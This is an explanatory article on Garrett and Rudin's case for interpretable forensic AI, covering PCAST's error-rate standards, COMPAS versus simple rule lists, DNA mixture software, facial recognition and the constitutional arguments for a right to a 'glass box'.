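# Garrett and Rudin's "Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics": the case for forensic AI that courts can understand

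## What is the paper, and which failures of forensic science does it answer?

In October 2023 the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, both of Duke University, published *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper discusses three uses of artificial intelligence in criminal cases: software that interprets mixed DNA samples, facial recognition, and scores that estimate a person's risk of reoffending. In all three areas, Garrett and Rudin argue, law enforcement has come to rely on "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot follow. They think models that people can understand may well be more accurate, and they reject the assumption, which both champions and critics of black boxes tend to share, that a system must be opaque to be accurate. They conclude that the government should carry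 a substantial burden to use a black box against a defendant, and they call on judges and legislators to protect a right to interpretable forensic AI.

In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences warned that American courts were admitting forensic evidence whose accuracy nobody had measured. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, reached a similar view in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council also recommended that automated methods replace much of the examiner's judgment. In "Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics", Garrett and Rudin ask what courts should demand of those methods.

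### Black-box, interpretable, explainable, transparent

A predictive model uses data about a case to produce an answer, such as whether two photographs show the same face. Garrett and Rudin call a model a "black box" if people cannot understand it, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps its workings secret. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a roadmap for forensic laboratories, also distinguishes trade secrecy from computational complexity.

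The opposite is an interpretable or "glass box" model. In his lecture slides *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025), which point to the PNAS paper for key terms, Garrett defines it as a model whose calculations people can inherently understand, including which factors it used and how it combined them. His example is a rule for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes, and no new arrest for everyone else. A defendant can apply the rule by hand and see which fact about him produced the prediction.

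An explainable model comes with a separate explanation of its answer, produced afterward. In image recognition, this is often a heat map highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Garrett shows a photograph of a husky with two such maps, one for the label "husky" and one for the label "flute". The second map shows which parts of the picture mattered, but doesn't explain why they would indicate a flute.

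A transparent model is one whose formula or code the owner has disclosed. Garrett also includes the training data, since outsiders need both to test the model properly. A model can be transparent without being interpretable, and the reverse is also possible. If a company publishes the code of a face-recognition network and its fifty million numerical weights, a defence expert can run the network on new faces and count its mistakes, but she can't work out from the code and weights why it matched two particular photographs. If a vendor sells the short rearrest rule above but keeps it as a trade secret, the defendant sees only the words "high risk", although he could quickly understand the rule if it were disclosed. Both products are black boxes by Garrett and Rudin's definition. A court order to disclose is enough to fix the problem with the secret rule, but the network would have to be replaced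 with another kind of model.

### How an examiner compares two patterns

In most forensic comparisons, an examiner decides whether an item from a crime scene, such as a cartridge case, has the same source as an item of known origin, such as a case the laboratory fired from the suspect's gun. For some materials, an instrument takes the measurements. A chemist can use one to compare a paint scraping from a wall with paint from a suspect's car, and anyone can inspect the measurements and the criterion for calling the two paints the same.

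With fingerprints and toolmarks (the marks that a gun leaves on ammunition), by contrast, a trained person compares two patterns and judges whether they are similar enough. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, point out that this procedure yields neither a measure of the similarity nor the level of similarity that the examiner required. The court receives only the conclusion. For firearms work, the written standard of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners lets members declare a common origin when two sets of marks are in "sufficient agreement". It defines agreement as sufficient when the examiner is convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely. PCAST rightly called this circular.

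For most of the twentieth century, examiners answered questions about accuracy by citing their experience. Albright and colleagues give the example of a witness who puts his error rate at zero because every defendant he has testified against was found guilty, though his testimony may have contributed to those verdicts. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases.

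DNA analysis gave outsiders an independent check on forensic evidence. By 2016 it had exonerated 342 defendants, many of whom juries had convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony. It also let the FBI re-examine its own hair comparisons. In 80 of those cases, examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, but DNA analysis showed that in nine of the 80, or 11 percent, the hairs came from different people.

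### The 2009 report

Congress ordered a general review, and the Academy's committee published it in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The committee described a fragmented system rather than a few rogue analysts. Training was uneven, there were few common standards, and many routine methods had little peer-reviewed research behind them. The committee found the most serious problems in pattern comparison. Many of its branches had no well-defined way to determine error rates and no studies of the rarity of the features examiners relied on. The committee wrote that much forensic evidence entered criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation".

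The committee recommended research into accuracy and examiner bias, mandatory accreditation of laboratories and certification of examiners, and a new federal agency independent of police and prosecutors. Congress never created the agency. Smaller bodies followed instead: a National Commission on Forensic Science to advise the Justice Department, a set of standards committees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a research centre called CSAFE, which Garrett co-directed when the PNAS paper appeared. The Trump administration's Justice Department ended the commission in 2017, and the prosecutors' national association applauded, as Discover magazine reported. In the same article, the criminologist Simon Cole said of the reforms prompted by the 2009 report, "They failed to penetrate the courts."

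### What PCAST asked of a forensic method

In 2015, President Obama asked PCAST whether scientists could do more to improve forensic science. The council concluded that the field lacked a clear standard of scientific validity and an evaluation of each method against that standard.

PCAST's standard has two parts, which match the wording of Rule 702. Judges use this federal evidence rule to screen expert testimony for reliability, a task the Supreme Court gave them in its 1993 *Daubert* ruling. The rule requires "reliable principles and methods", which PCAST tied to *foundational validity*. A method is foundationally valid if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means that an examiner who sees the same samples again gives the same answer, and reproducible means that other examiners give it too.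 The rule also requires that the expert has applied the method reliably to the facts of the case, which PCAST tied to *validity as applied*. The examiner must have shown in tests that she can do the work, and must not claim more in court than the studies support.

How researchers establish a method's foundational validity depends on how much judgment the method requires. PCAST calls a method objective if the laboratory has specified every step so fully that the person carrying it out uses little or no judgment. Researchers can then check each step separately. Fingerprint comparison has no such steps to check, so the council proposed treating the examiner as a black box. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners many independent pairs of samples of known origin and count the wrong answers. The name is confusing here because "black-box" describes the kind of test, not the kind of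 model being tested, and researchers can run the same sort of test on a perfectly interpretable model.

The council said that experience, certification, professional consensus and codes of ethics could not substitute for such tests. In November, the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represented 2,500 elected and appointed district attorneys, wrote to Obama to object to the report's logic. PCAST (2017) responded to comments from stakeholders in an addendum the following January.

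### From error counts to an error rate

For the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, researchers assembled 744 pairs, each made up of a latent print (the often partial kind found at crime scenes) and a known print. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. To make the non-matching pairs hard, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. Each of 169 examiners then judged 100 pairs, calling each an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

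For a defendant the error that matters most is the false positive, an identification when the prints come from different people. Leaving out inconclusive answers, the examiners judged non-matching pairs 3,628 times and made six false identifications. The estimated false-positive rate is

6 / 3,628 = 0.17 percent, or about 1 in 604.

Six is a small number, and another run of the study might have produced three errors or ten. PCAST therefore also calculated an upper bound, the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result. The idea is easiest to see when there are no errors at all. If examiners get 25 out of 25 comparisons right, the true error rate *p* could still be well above zero. One looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run of 25 would happen only 5 percent of the time:

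(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 11 percent, or roughly 1 in 9.

For six errors in 3,628 judgments, the same method gives an error rate of 0.33 percent, or 1 in 306. At that rate, six or fewer errors would turn up only 5 percent of the time. PCAST held that juries should hear this figure because understating the error rate is more dangerous than overstating it.

| Study | False positives among conclusive answers on different-source pairs | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
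|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Firearms, four "closed-set" studies | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |

The rate in the bottom row is low because of the study design. In a closed-set study, the right gun is always among the candidates, so an examiner can get a perfect score by always picking the closest match. The head of the Defense Department's forensic laboratory compared this to a Sudoku, in which early answers help to fill in later ones. He then funded the Ames study, in which the right gun might be missing, as it might be in a real case.

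Even the better numbers have limitations. The calculation assumes that every judgment is independent and has the same chance of error, but five of the 218 examiners in the Ames study made 20 of its 22 false identifications. PCAST also left out inconclusive answers because a prosecutor will rarely bring an inconclusive result to court. Examiners in that study gave such answers for a third of the different-source comparisons, and counting them would lower the estimated rate to 1 in 99. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-box Studies*, examine the limitations of such studies and suggest ways to overcome them.

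### The verdicts

PCAST accepted latent fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid but warned that its false-positive rate was substantial and probably higher than jurors expected. Mock jurors in one study had guessed 1 in 5.5 million. The Miami-Dade researchers thought that 35 of their 42 errors might have been clerical, and excluding those lowers the upper bound on the false-positive rate to 1 in 73. PCAST objected to excluding errors after the fact, and it noted that rates in real casework might be higher still because the examiners knew they were being tested. It also worried about circular reasoning, because FBI scientists had found that in more than 90 percent of identifications the examiner changed the features marked on the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's.

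Firearms comparison did not meet the council's standard, which called for properly designed studies from more than one group. The council found only one, the Ames study, which no journal had published. The council left admissibility to the courts but asked that any firearms expert who testified report the Ames error rates.

PCAST considered DNA analysis valid for samples from one person and simple mixtures from two. Complex mixtures, such as the traces that several people leave on a door handle, are much harder to interpret because the analyst often cannot tell how many people contributed. PCAST rejected the older practice of interpreting them by judgment and simplified calculation. It called the software that was replacing this practice a major improvement, and considered some programs valid for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent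 of the DNA.

This software, known as probabilistic genotyping, reports a likelihood ratio, which is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is a source of the DNA than if someone else is. The ratio multiplies the odds supported by the rest of the case, so a ratio of 1,000 does not by itself mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the DNA is his. The FBI's figures allow a rough equivalent for fingerprints. Examiners declared a match for 92.5 percent of same-source pairs and 0.17 percent of different-source pairs, so a declared match is about 560 times more probable if the prints share a source. If the other evidence puts the odds at 100 to 1 against the suspect being the source, a declared match changes them to 5.6 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 85 percent. If the false-match rate is at its upper bound of 1 in 306, the probability is 74 percent. These fingerprint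 figures are averages over all the examiners and prints in one study, whereas genotyping software computes a ratio for the particular sample.

### The opening for algorithms

PCAST thought laboratories could either run more black-box studies of fingerprint and firearms examiners or replace the examiners' judgment with an objective method, and it considered the second more important. It asked NIST to lead work on objective methods for fingerprints, firearms and, in some circumstances, complex DNA mixtures, with large public datasets and prize competitions. Citing the progress of machine learning in face recognition and medical imaging, it expected fully automated fingerprint and firearms analysis "in the near future". A computer could make millions of comparisons, so researchers could measure its error rate far more precisely than an examiner's.

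That forecast was premature. According to an undated brief from the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence, most AI applications for forensic evidence were still in research and development. Algorithms did reach the courts, but of the three uses that Garrett and Rudin name in their abstract, only the analysis of DNA mixtures was on PCAST's list. Risk scores, for example, predict what a person will do rather than compare patterns.

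The council's definition of "objective" also has a gap. The council counts a procedure as objective if it leaves little or nothing to human judgment, and a neural network with fifty million weights easily meets that condition. But the council trusted objective methods because researchers could check them step by step, and the steps inside such a network do not correspond to anything a person could check as right or wrong. The network can therefore be objective and still need the outside testing that PCAST devised for human examiners.

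*From understanding to justifying*, an article on AI-based forensic evidence, attributes part of the acceptance of DNA software to statisticians knowing what every parameter in the model represents. For them, the software is closer to a glass box. Vendors have often kept defendants from examining it by claiming trade secrecy, so Garrett and Rudin's first example, DNA software, is largely a problem of disclosure, while facial recognition is also a problem of complexity.

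### Where the paper stands among its neighbours

The paper appeared in a PNAS special feature of eight articles on science and law. The neuroscientist Thomas Albright edited it with the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, who had earlier co-chaired PCAST's panel of legal advisers. In their introduction Albright and colleagues draw three principles from the two reports:

- Researchers must validate a forensic method on samples of known origin and so arrive at a number for its accuracy.
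- Scientists should study the perceptual and cognitive causes of error and bias in pattern comparison, and find ways to reduce them.
- Police and courts must learn the limits of a method's accuracy and take them into account.

Most of the other contributors work within these principles. Peter Stout, who runs Houston's crime laboratory, describes testing examiners without their knowledge by slipping fake evidence into their daily caseload. William Thompson models how a small shift in an examiner's threshold for declaring a match changes the number of innocent people convicted. The editors put Garrett and Rudin under a separate theme, "The New Threats", which covers the loss of privacy and transparency that new technology brings. They find the case for interpretable AI compelling, but add that human examiners would largely fail to meet the same standard of interpretability.

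Garrett and Rudin keep the reports' requirements that accuracy be measured and error be openly acknowledged. Their own claim about performance concerns measurable accuracy, so evidence could refute it. They also want the people in the courtroom to be able to understand how a method reached its answer, which none of the three principles requires. PCAST did take some interest in how methods work. It praised the FBI for "white-box" studies of how examiners reach their decisions, and it wanted proof that DNA software correctly implements its own formulas. But a subjective method could pass PCAST's test of foundational validity while its inner workings remained unknown, as fingerprint comparison did.

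One reason to want more than an average error rate is that it doesn't show whether something went wrong in a particular case. Rudin told Quanta Magazine, in *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, about engineers who looked over one of her models and objected that neutral cables should not be in it. They were right. The database contained an error, which they could catch because they could read the model.

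The closest forensic example comes from New York City, whose medical examiner used its own software to interpret DNA mixtures. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code. According to Garrett and Rudin (2024) in *The Right to a Glass Box*, a series of concerns about accuracy then emerged, and the city later stopped using the program. The case is a good argument for disclosure but weaker support for interpretability, because the experts who read the code could understand it. If the program had been a large neural network, the office could have fully complied with the order and still given the defence very little it could understand.

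## Does interpretable AI have to be less accurate?

Garrett and Rudin think interpretable AI doesn't have to be less accurate, and much of their legal argument depends on this. If the most accurate system were always one that nobody could understand, a judge who insisted on understanding the evidence would have to accept less accurate evidence. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, they go further, claiming that black boxes perform "predictably worse" in settings like the criminal system.

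Garrett and Rudin dispute the widespread belief that interpretable AI has to be less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that shows models becoming less accurate as they become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data. In forensic science, *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* likewise describes the gains from algorithms as often coming with a loss of transparency and explainability.

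Garrett and Rudin distinguish tabular data, such as a person's age and number of past convictions, from raw data, such as images, sound and long texts. They argue that most modern methods are about equally accurate on tabular data, including some that produce very short models. They accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for raw data, but they think designers can make these networks interpretable. Risk scores use tabular data and facial recognition uses images, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

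### Why a black box might do worse in court

Criminal justice records are poor data for any model. Police officers and court clerks enter the information alongside their main work, and much of it is missing. In 2021, Virginia's sentencing commission reported that 45 percent of the cases it examined lacked the defendant's gender, and 68 percent of larceny cases lacked the value of the stolen goods. That year, about 40 percent of American law enforcement agencies sent no crime data to the FBI. The records are also selective, because many crimes never reach the police and officers have discretion over how to record the rest.

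A flexible model can fit quirks in its training records that won't recur in new cases, so its extra complexity may not make it more accurate. This helps explain why a simple model can be as accurate. It doesn't show that the flexible model is less accurate, because developers can check for this problem by testing a model on cases they held back from training.

The second problem is that errors in a black box can go unnoticed. The FBI's statistics for weighing DNA matches contained simple mathematical mistakes for over fifteen years, and outsiders could not catch them because the bureau had not published the figures. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. By her count, staff must enter more than 130 answers to compute it. If they mistype 1 percent of answers, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

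1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73 percent.

For a rule with three inputs it is about 3 percent, and the defendant can check all three. But openness doesn't prevent mistakes. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that officials had miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases, although it is a public checklist with only nine factors.

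People also misapply models they can't understand. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. Even a judge who knows can't tell how much to adjust the score for the charge, because the model's weights are secret. New Mexico's version of the Public Safety Assessment also leaves out the seriousness of the charge, but a judge can see that from the formula, which gives two points for being 22 or younger, three for having another charge pending, and so on, up to a maximum of 13.

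A separate explanation of a black box is a poor substitute for an interpretable model. If the explanation reproduces the black box's output for 90 percent of people, it gets the other 10 percent wrong, and the judge has no way to know which group the defendant is in. Three defence lawyers interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* similarly feared that laboratory examiners would run commercial software without knowing when it was unsuitable.

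These last two problems arise when people use a system, so a standard accuracy test on clean, held-back data would miss them. They are the better support for the claim that black boxes do worse, but nobody has measured how much accuracy courts lose this way. Garrett and Rudin also acknowledge that judges often disregard even the risk scores they can read.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin's wider argument comes from her experience building models. Her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and starting again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted an interpretable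 model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin thinks researchers overestimate the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models, partly because journals tend to reject papers that report small gains. This encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and its rivals carelessly. She allows that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but says she has never come across one. The fields she lists (healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance) produce a lot of tabular data, so her experience is weaker evidence about images.

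Why should an accurate simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is close to the best achievable:

error(model) ≤ error(best model) + a small tolerance.

When the data are limited and the outcome depends heavily on chance, many different models will fit about equally well. With so many different models, at least one is probably both simple and accurate, although finding it may take a lot of computation.

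Rudin says "probably," so the argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee finding one. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* illustrates how many models can perform almost equally well. Using six yes-or-no facts from the records of 7,214 people with COMPAS scores, the researchers generated 350 nearly optimal models. All 350 were logistic regressions, which add up weighted factors and are already fairly simple. The result therefore shows that many simple models can perform about equally well, but not that any of them matches the best complex model. Testing that would require building both kinds and comparing them.

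### The rearrest rule against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues did this for rearrest. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The researchers set λ, the penalty for length, at 0.005 for most of this work, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a percent of the training cases to be included. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates the best score that any completed version of a partial list could reach, and drops the partial list if it has already found a list that scores better. When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data.

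One result is the rule Garrett uses in his lectures, which predicts rearrest if a person has more than three prior crimes, is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes.

Marcus and Alan are invented defendants. Marcus is 19 and has no record. The rule predicts from his age and sex alone that police will arrest him again. Alan is 45 and has three prior crimes. He meets none of the rule's conditions, so it predicts no arrest, though one more prior crime would reverse that. Marcus's lawyer can immediately object that a 19-year-old woman with no record would get the opposite prediction.

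For the comparison, the researchers used records of people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46 percent faced a new charge within two years. The researchers split these records into ten parts, learned rules from nine, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of rearrest. The rule lists, all close variants of the one above, were right 66.5 percent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 percent, a difference well within the variation between the ten parts.

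Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reached a similar result with data from the same county. They showed short descriptions of defendants to 400 people recruited online, who predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. They also fitted two simple regressions, one using the seven facts participants saw and the other using only age and total prior convictions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the two-factor regression performed almost identically to COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment.

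| Study | Simple model | COMPAS | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | 66.5% (short rule lists) | 66.0% | none |
| Dressel and Farid | 66.6% (regression, seven facts) | 65.4% | 62% |
| Lin and colleagues | 68% (regression, the participants' facts) | 65% | 64% |

None of these figures is impressive. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone in the first study would have been correct 54 percent of the time, and the rule lists were still wrong about one person in three.

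The comparison with COMPAS is also weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Dressel and Farid said that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, objects that the risk score uses only six and that the other answers assess a person's needs. If so, the chance of a typing error affecting the score falls from 73 to about 6 percent. Rudin thinks that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. The comparison may therefore have been between two fairly simple models, one of them secret. Another part of the same study provides better evidence against complexity. Angelino and colleagues also tested more complicated methods, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

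equivant also complained that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their two-factor scale on the same people. The rule lists avoid that fault because the researchers tested them on people left out of the training. But those people came from the same county and the same years, so the test says little about how the rules would do elsewhere.

The percentage of correct answers can also hide what a simple model loses. When Lin and colleagues predicted violent crime, which only 11 percent of people went on to commit, COMPAS and their regression were both right 89 percent of the time, the same score as predicting that nobody will reoffend. On other data, they gave the regression ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. It got hardly any more yes-or-no answers right, but it ranked people by risk more accurately. A court that needs a ranking may want a model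 with more than three conditions, though a regression with fifteen factors is still far from a black box.

Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones, even though the lists did not use race. A possible reason can be read from the rules, which use age and prior crimes. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more prior crimes (4.4 against 2.6). The news organisation ProPublica had tried to infer whether COMPAS depended on race by fitting a simpler model to its scores. Rudin argues that this model misrepresented how COMPAS treats age, so ProPublica's conclusion about race did not follow.

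Rules in a Rashomon set can also disagree about a particular defendant. When the researchers restricted CORELS to age and prior crimes, it produced another rule about as accurate as COMPAS. This one predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Marcus is low risk under this rule but not under the earlier one. Their overall accuracy gives a judge no reason to prefer either, but because both rules are readable, Marcus's lawyer can see the disagreement and argue about it.

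### Can an image model show its reasoning?

Babic and Cohen (2023) agree with Rudin that after-the-fact explanations are often worth very little. They think interpretable models can be useful where appropriate, but that they involve "real trade-offs" in performance, in medicine and elsewhere.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that classifies by comparing parts. During training, the network selects small patches of the photographs as prototypes, such as the typical head or feathers of a blue jay. Given a new photograph, it looks for patches that resemble its prototypes, scores each resemblance, adds up the weighted scores for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. Unlike a heat map added later, these comparisons are part of the calculation, so a user can see which patch the network compared with which prototype and how much each comparison counted.

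Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues had built them from, so an image model doesn't always have to lose accuracy to become more interpretable. The networks are still only partly interpretable, because ordinary neural-network layers determine how similar two patches are. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched a red cap to a red cap, but not exactly why it gave the match a particular score.

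### DNA mixtures

DNA software starts from a laboratory signal that scientists understand well. Laboratories examine about twenty places in the genome. At each place, a person has two versions of a stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and laboratories label these versions with numbers. The instrument shows each version it detects as a peak, and people who contributed more DNA generally have taller peaks.

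Suppose a two-person sample shows peaks 12, 14, 16 and 17 at one place, and the victim, a known contributor, has 12 and 14. Ignoring errors, the other person must have 16 and 17. If the suspect has that pair and is the source, the probability of these peaks is about 1. If the source is someone else, the probability is the share of the population with that pair. If version 16 makes up 10 percent of copies in the population and version 17 makes up 20 percent, that share is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25. Ratios from separate places multiply, so ten results like this one would give about 95 trillion.

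Mixtures become difficult to interpret when peaks are missing. If the 17 does not appear, the suspect might still be the source, but so might someone with two copies of 16, or someone with a 12 and a 16 whose 12 matches the victim's. Probabilistic genotyping software goes through the possible combinations, calculates how well each would explain the peaks, and weights each by how common it is. The calculation depends on assumptions about how often peaks drop out, how often copying errors create false ones, and how many people contributed.

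An expert with access to the program can examine each assumption, change it and see how the ratio changes. She can't retrace the whole calculation by hand, because some programs sample the combinations at random. Programs built on different assumptions can also disagree about the same sample. But specialists can understand the method that laboratories already use, so this case shows little sign of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The method isn't interpretable in the way the rearrest rule is, because no juror could work through it.

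### Faces

Facial recognition software first finds the face in a picture and locates points such as the centres of the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Some systems then measure distances between these points and store them as a "faceprint". A neural network instead computes a list of numbers from the pixels. Developers train it on large sets of photographs to give similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for different people. To search a database, the software compares lists and returns the closest. Raising the similarity required for a match reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. Garrett and Rudin note that the features a network uses are not easy to describe.

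In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that they misidentified Black faces more often than white ones, in some cases up to a hundred times as often. NIST continues to test algorithms and has reported improvements in accuracy, so that ratio shouldn't be applied to current products. NIST found the disparity by counting mistakes, which doesn't require an interpretable model, but those counts can't show why a program matched a particular defendant.

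No one has demonstrated an interpretable face-recognition system as accurate as the best black boxes. The image study Garrett and Rudin rely on concerned birds. Its network learns prototypes for a fixed list of species, whereas police software must compare people who were not in its training data. A designer might adapt the method to faces, but matching black boxes on birds doesn't establish that it would match them on faces.

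### Fingerprints and cartridge cases

PCAST wanted objective methods for both fingerprints and cartridge cases, and some programs for each score features that an examiner can point to. A fingerprint program can pair up the places where ridges end or split and measure how closely their positions and directions agree. A cartridge-case program can divide one image into small squares, search for each in the other image, and count how many turn up in the same arrangement. Anyone can look at the pairs or squares and dispute them. A deep network given the two whole images might use fainter details, but it wouldn't necessarily produce anything comparable to inspect.

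Turning a similarity score into a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often prints or cartridge cases from different sources score as high. According to *From understanding to justifying*, most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and suitable for producing such ratios. The paper also reports that deep learning works very well for this purpose in biometrics, and predicts that more fields will adopt it. This seriously challenges Garrett and Rudin's position on raw data, since a black box may be the only available system that gives a number at all. To show that an interpretable program is just as accurate, researchers would have to run it and a black box on the same difficult pairs of known origin and compare their error rates.

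## What do Garrett and Rudin ask of courts and lawmakers?

In the PNAS paper, Garrett and Rudin call for "judicial rulings and legislation to safeguard a right to interpretable forensic AI", with "a substantial burden" on the government to justify any black box. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, they explain that courts would presume that forensic AI must be interpretable. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show "something like a compelling state interest". American judges associate that phrase with their strictest form of review, the kind they apply to laws that classify people by race.

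Garrett and Rudin describe two ways the government might succeed. An agency might have a national security reason to hide part of a model from the public, but independent researchers would still have to vet the model, and defence lawyers would still need one they could understand. Or a new black box might have "a powerful performance advantage". If the government could show why no interpretable model would do, it could use the black box and supply an after-the-fact explanation with each answer. Garrett and Rudin give no figure for how large the advantage must be. Allowing the black box on these terms is also awkward for them, because they consider such explanations misleading in criminal cases.

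Garrett and Rudin want legislatures to set rules that apply beyond the courtroom. Any AI whose output could help police investigate and convict someone should be interpretable, and its developers should have validated it on adequate data. The requirements could be lighter outside law enforcement, for example when an airport uses face recognition to speed up security checks. But if police can later search the airport's images, the case for interpretable AI becomes strong again.

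### Why the burden depends on accuracy

In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to let independent scientists review the DNA-mixture software used against a defendant named Foley. The judges reasoned that "it would not be possible to market" the program if anyone could have it for free. On this view, secrecy makes the software profitable, the profit funds its development, and the public gets better evidence.

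Garrett and Rudin dispute the last step, arguing that if an open model would work equally well, the public gains nothing from secrecy and a court has very little to weigh against the defendant's rights. Companies might earn less, but the government has no duty to buy an opaque product when an understandable one would do. Researchers already give away LRmix Studio, an open-source program for DNA mixtures. A vendor worried about competitors can also disclose its code under seal.

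The argument is strongest for risk scores, where short rules have matched COMPAS. It is weaker for facial recognition, where nobody has shown that an interpretable system can match the best black boxes. Because the government carries the burden of proof, that uncertainty would count against the police, and the rule would for now work as a ban. Garrett and Rudin accept this. Several dozen localities have stopped using facial recognition, which Garrett and Rudin call an appropriate response in the absence of a glass box. But if the searches find culprits whom detectives and eyewitnesses would miss, a ban would leave some crimes unsolved, and pointing out that vendors have no right to their profits doesn't answer that objection.

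### Discovery and due process

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence any material evidence that suggests innocence or undermines a prosecution witness. This applies even if the defence doesn't ask, and it includes evidence held by the police. Federal discovery rules also require prosecutors to hand over the results of scientific tests. These rules are harder to apply to AI because a private vendor often holds the code and training data, while the prosecutor may have only a report of the result.

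Garrett and Rudin argue that unless the system is a glass box, disclosure cannot help the defence challenge its calculations. One of their own examples, *State v. Chun* (2008), suggests otherwise. New Jersey's supreme court ordered the maker of a breathalyzer to open its secret source code to independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors. Disclosure was enough because people could understand the code, which they could not do with a large neural network.

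Defendants also have a right to effective counsel, and the Supreme Court has recognised that in some cases the only reasonable defence involves consulting an expert. Courts sometimes refuse poor defendants the money to hire one. A model that a lawyer can check without an expert would help these defendants most.

Due process protections are weaker at bail hearings, at sentencing and during investigations than at trial. Garrett and Rudin want glass boxes there too because, they argue, the government has little reason to use anything else. Their argument for those stages therefore relies more on their claim that glass boxes can be as accurate as black boxes.

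### Confrontation

The Sixth Amendment lets defendants confront the witnesses against them, and the Supreme Court has applied it to forensic analysts since 2009. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court held that a prosecution expert may not tell the jury what an absent analyst reported, even to explain the basis of her own opinion. Judge Furman, who chairs the federal courts' evidence committee, reports that most lower courts seem to have read *Smith* as also barring the expert from relying on the absent analyst's report (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

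An expert who presents a program's output is in a similar position, because the program did the analysis and no one can cross-examine it. Garrett and Rudin argue that the expert can answer questions about the analysis only if she knows which factors the program relied on. If the defence asks why a face-recognition network picked this man, she can't explain it, even if she has the complete code.

The right of confrontation is therefore a good basis for demanding a model that people can understand, but the law is unsettled. The right covers "testimonial" statements, and legal scholars still debate whether a machine's output can be one.

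### Equal protection

The Equal Protection Clause forbids purposeful discrimination. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a defendant has had to prove that purpose, and evidence that a practice affects one race more than others is not enough. If the program is a black box, he may be unable to find out whether it uses race at all. Disclosure would show him this for a short formula, but for a network trained on photographs, he would also need to know which features it had learned to use.

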